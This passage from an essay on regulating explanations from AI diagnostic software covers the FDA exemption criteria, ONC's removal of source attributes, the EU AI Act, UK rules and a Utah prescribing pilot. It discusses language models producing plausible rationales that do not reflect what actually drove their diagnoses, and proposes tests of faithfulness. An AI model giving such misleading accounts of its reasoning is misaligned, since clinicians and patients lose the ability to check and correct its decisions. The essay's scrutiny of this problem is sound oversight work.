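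The exemption also depends on the software's intended use. A company could sell a model for outpatient clinics, where it might be exempt, and a doctor could then use it in the emergency department, where she would get the same rationale but have less time to check it.

A product that fails the fourth criterion isn't illegal, but the company has to meet FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The criterion therefore describes the explanation that lets a company avoid FDA oversight, rather than a general duty to explain diagnoses.

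### What FDA leaves unsaid about language models

FDA's commissioner presented the January guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They add that it doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, though the current version lists "AI/ML techniques" once, among the methods that a company might describe. The guidance doesn't mention generative AI, and Covington concludes that developers of chatbots for clinicians still don't know how FDA will treat them.

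The recommendations are poorly suited to language models. A company can list the inputs of a risk calculator, but a model that reads the whole chart has thousands of possible inputs, and describing them as "everything in the record" would be accurate but not useful. FDA also wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data behind the software represent their patients, but a hospital software company that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not know what was in the training data. It can still describe the patients on whom it tested the finished product.

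The easiest way to give a clinician patient-specific reasons is to have the model write them. A fluent paragraph that names some findings and cites a guideline looks like the basis for a recommendation and could help a company argue that its product is exempt. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make rationales plausible, but no comparable reason to test whether they are faithful, since a bad result would weaken the argument for exemption.

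### Source attributes, until 28 December

A second set of US rules covers the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, an ONC rule known as HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to provide 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover: who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance in validation, and how the developer will maintain it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expected language models to count as predictive tools if the record software's developer supplied them to support decisions.

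These requirements end on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing them, and it did so in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The rule also drops the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this requirement included monitoring tools for changes in performance over time.

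Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The law firm Reed Smith adds that ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, not doctors at the bedside.

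That is a good objection. A doctor treating a breathless patient doesn't need a description of the training data, but the committee that bought the system does, and low readership among doctors isn't evidence that the committee doesn't use it. A hospital that wants this information will now have to require it in its contract.

Nonalgorithmic also argues that, for the many tools outside FDA's device review, the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum. This slightly overstates the change. A tool is exempt from device review as decision support only if it meets the fourth criterion, and FDA's recommended disclosures include much of the same information as the source attributes. But a company doesn't have to apply to FDA for the exemption, so often nobody will check those disclosures unless a hospital does.

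For auditing a rationale, the loss is smaller than it seems, because the source attributes describe a tool in general and none of the categories covers why it reached a particular diagnosis. A hospital with all 31 attributes would know how often the system was right in validation, and perhaps that it reads triage entries, but not whether the triage entry determined this woman's diagnosis.

### The EU and the UK

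The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes nearly the opposite approach from the US exemption, imposing explanation requirements on the software it regulates most heavily, which it calls "high-risk". This category includes AI systems that are medical devices and need an outside body's assessment before sale. Under EU device law, most software that informs a diagnosis needs this assessment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A developer could comply with both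 articles by supplying rationales with a warning against relying on them too much.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from whoever used the AI system, of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients but not diagnosis as such. Under Article 86, the breathless woman might be able to demand an explanation if a hospital in the EU had used AI to decide how long she should wait, but probably not if the AI had only told her doctor that she had heart failure.

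The Act's rules on the high-risk uses in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those on AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Diagnostic software that is a medical device therefore doesn't have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet, but it must comply with device law.

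The overlap between the two laws is in dispute. The Act lets manufacturers combine its paperwork and assessment with those for devices, so that one outside body can check both. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising device law so that the Act's high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices only as far as later device rules adopted them. If that becomes law, those rules will mainly determine what a diagnostic system in Europe has to explain.

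The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, diagnostic software comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which were written long before language models needed regulating. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. The clearest sign of the agency's thinking on explanations is a set of principles it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers of machine-learning devices should communicate the device's logic "when available", which leaves open what they should do when nobody can state that logic.

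### Checking decisions in Utah

A regulator can also have doctors check an AI's decisions, whatever reasons it gives for them. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and supervision loosens in stages.

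| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before approving it |
| Up to the 500th | Every prescription, afterwards |
| After that | A sample each week |

The first stage protects patients directly, since a physician can stop a bad prescription. The second only measures how often the AI goes wrong, and the samples are small for that purpose. If 1% of prescriptions contained a serious error, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained none (0.99¹⁰⁰), so finding none in the first stage would be weak evidence of safety. The chance that all 500 were sound would be 0.7%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error.

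Review of this kind can reveal a lot even when nobody examines the reasons. In a six-state pilot, Medicare is using AI to help decide whether to pay for treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's refusals (22 of every 38). The public learned this only because a campaign group sued for the records.

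Utah's scheme would transfer poorly to an emergency department. Acne is common and seldom urgent, and a physician can judge a prescription for it fairly quickly. If one breathless patient in 50 had a clot, the first 100 would include about two, and a system that missed clots whenever a triage nurse had written "heart failure" could easily pass the first stage. Because dangerous cases are rare, the stages would have to depend on how many patients the system had assessed with clots or other conditions a doctor must not miss, rather than on the total number of patients.

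### What "basis" means

The word "basis" in the US statute could mean the information the software used, the evidence behind its advice, or whatever caused it to give that advice for a particular patient.

| Meaning of "basis" | What the breathless woman's doctor would learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The system read the triage entry, history, examination and BNP | Which of them mattered |
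| Evidence and validation | A guideline links these findings to heart failure, and the system was right in 80% of similar patients | Whether the guideline had anything to do with this diagnosis |
| Cause | Without the triage entry, the system would have put embolism first | Whether the diagnosis is right |

The distinction hardly matters for older kinds of decision support. The Wells score, a published checklist for pulmonary embolism, gives 1.5 points for surgery in the past four weeks, 1.5 for a pulse above 100, and 3 for signs of a clot in the leg, which means at least swelling and tenderness over the deep veins. A score above 4 means an embolism is likely. If the woman's pulse is above 100, a program that applied the score would give her 3 points, or 6 if her calf is also tender. The doctor could see the inputs and the published rule, which together would be the complete cause of the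 output. She could also see that pressing on the calf would settle whether her patient scored above 4.

Most of FDA's recommendations concern inputs and evidence. FDA also writes that clinicians benefit from understanding how the logic was applied to the patient, which comes closer to asking what caused the software's output. But its examples are matching a patient's data to guideline criteria, comparing them with a reference database, and ranking options by a set scheme. The developer of such software wrote the logic and can disclose it. A language model may cite the same guideline in its rationale without having followed it to reach the diagnosis.

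A company that relies on the generated rationale to show that its product is exempt is presenting that text as the basis for the diagnosis, and it ought to be able to show that the diagnosis was in fact based on it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that inputs and evidence are enough, because the statute concerns whether the clinician relies primarily on the software, and a doctor who has the chart and the guideline can reach her own conclusion without knowing what led the software to its diagnosis. But on that reading the rationale hardly matters, since she could do the same with only the diagnosis and a link to the guideline.

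### Should regulators require a test of faithfulness?

The main argument for requiring a test is that nobody but the regulator is well placed to demand one. A doctor can check a rationale against the chart but can't rerun the model, and a hospital may lack both the staff and the supplier's permission to run thousands of altered cases. The supplier can run such tests easily. They can also show that the model depends on something like the triage entry, which an overall accuracy figure could hide if the entries in the validation data were usually right.

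One objection is that wrong diagnoses, rather than unfaithful explanations, harm patients, so a regulator with limited staff might do better to demand larger accuracy trials. Faithful explanations don't reliably help either. The heatmaps that exposed a biased model didn't alert most clinicians to the bias. There is also no agreed test of faithfulness. Results vary with the kind of hint and where researchers insert it, so a company could choose the version of the test where its product did best.

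A pass mark for faithfulness could favour the more dangerous product. Suppose a misleading triage entry changes system A's diagnosis in 30 of 100 cases, and A's rationale mentions the entry in 27 of those 30. The same entry changes system B's diagnosis in two of the 100 cases, and B's rationale mentions it in neither. A scores 90% for faithfulness and B scores 0%, so a rule requiring 80% would admit A and reject B, although the entry misleads A 15 times as often. A company could also raise its score by having the model mention everything in the chart, because the rationale would then include every entry that influenced the diagnosis.

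These are strong objections to a pass mark but not to disclosure. FDA already recommends that companies describe how they validated an algorithm, and it could extend this recommendation to rationales. A company that offered a generated rationale as the basis for a recommendation would publish which details it altered, how often each alteration changed the diagnosis, how often the rationale mentioned the altered detail in those cases, and how often it cited details that made no difference. In the example, a hospital would see the counts of 30 and two alongside the rates of 90% and 0%, and would probably buy B. A company that didn't want to run the tests could still supply rationales, but it would have to label them as arguments for the diagnosis and show in some other way that a clinician could review the basis for the diagnosis.
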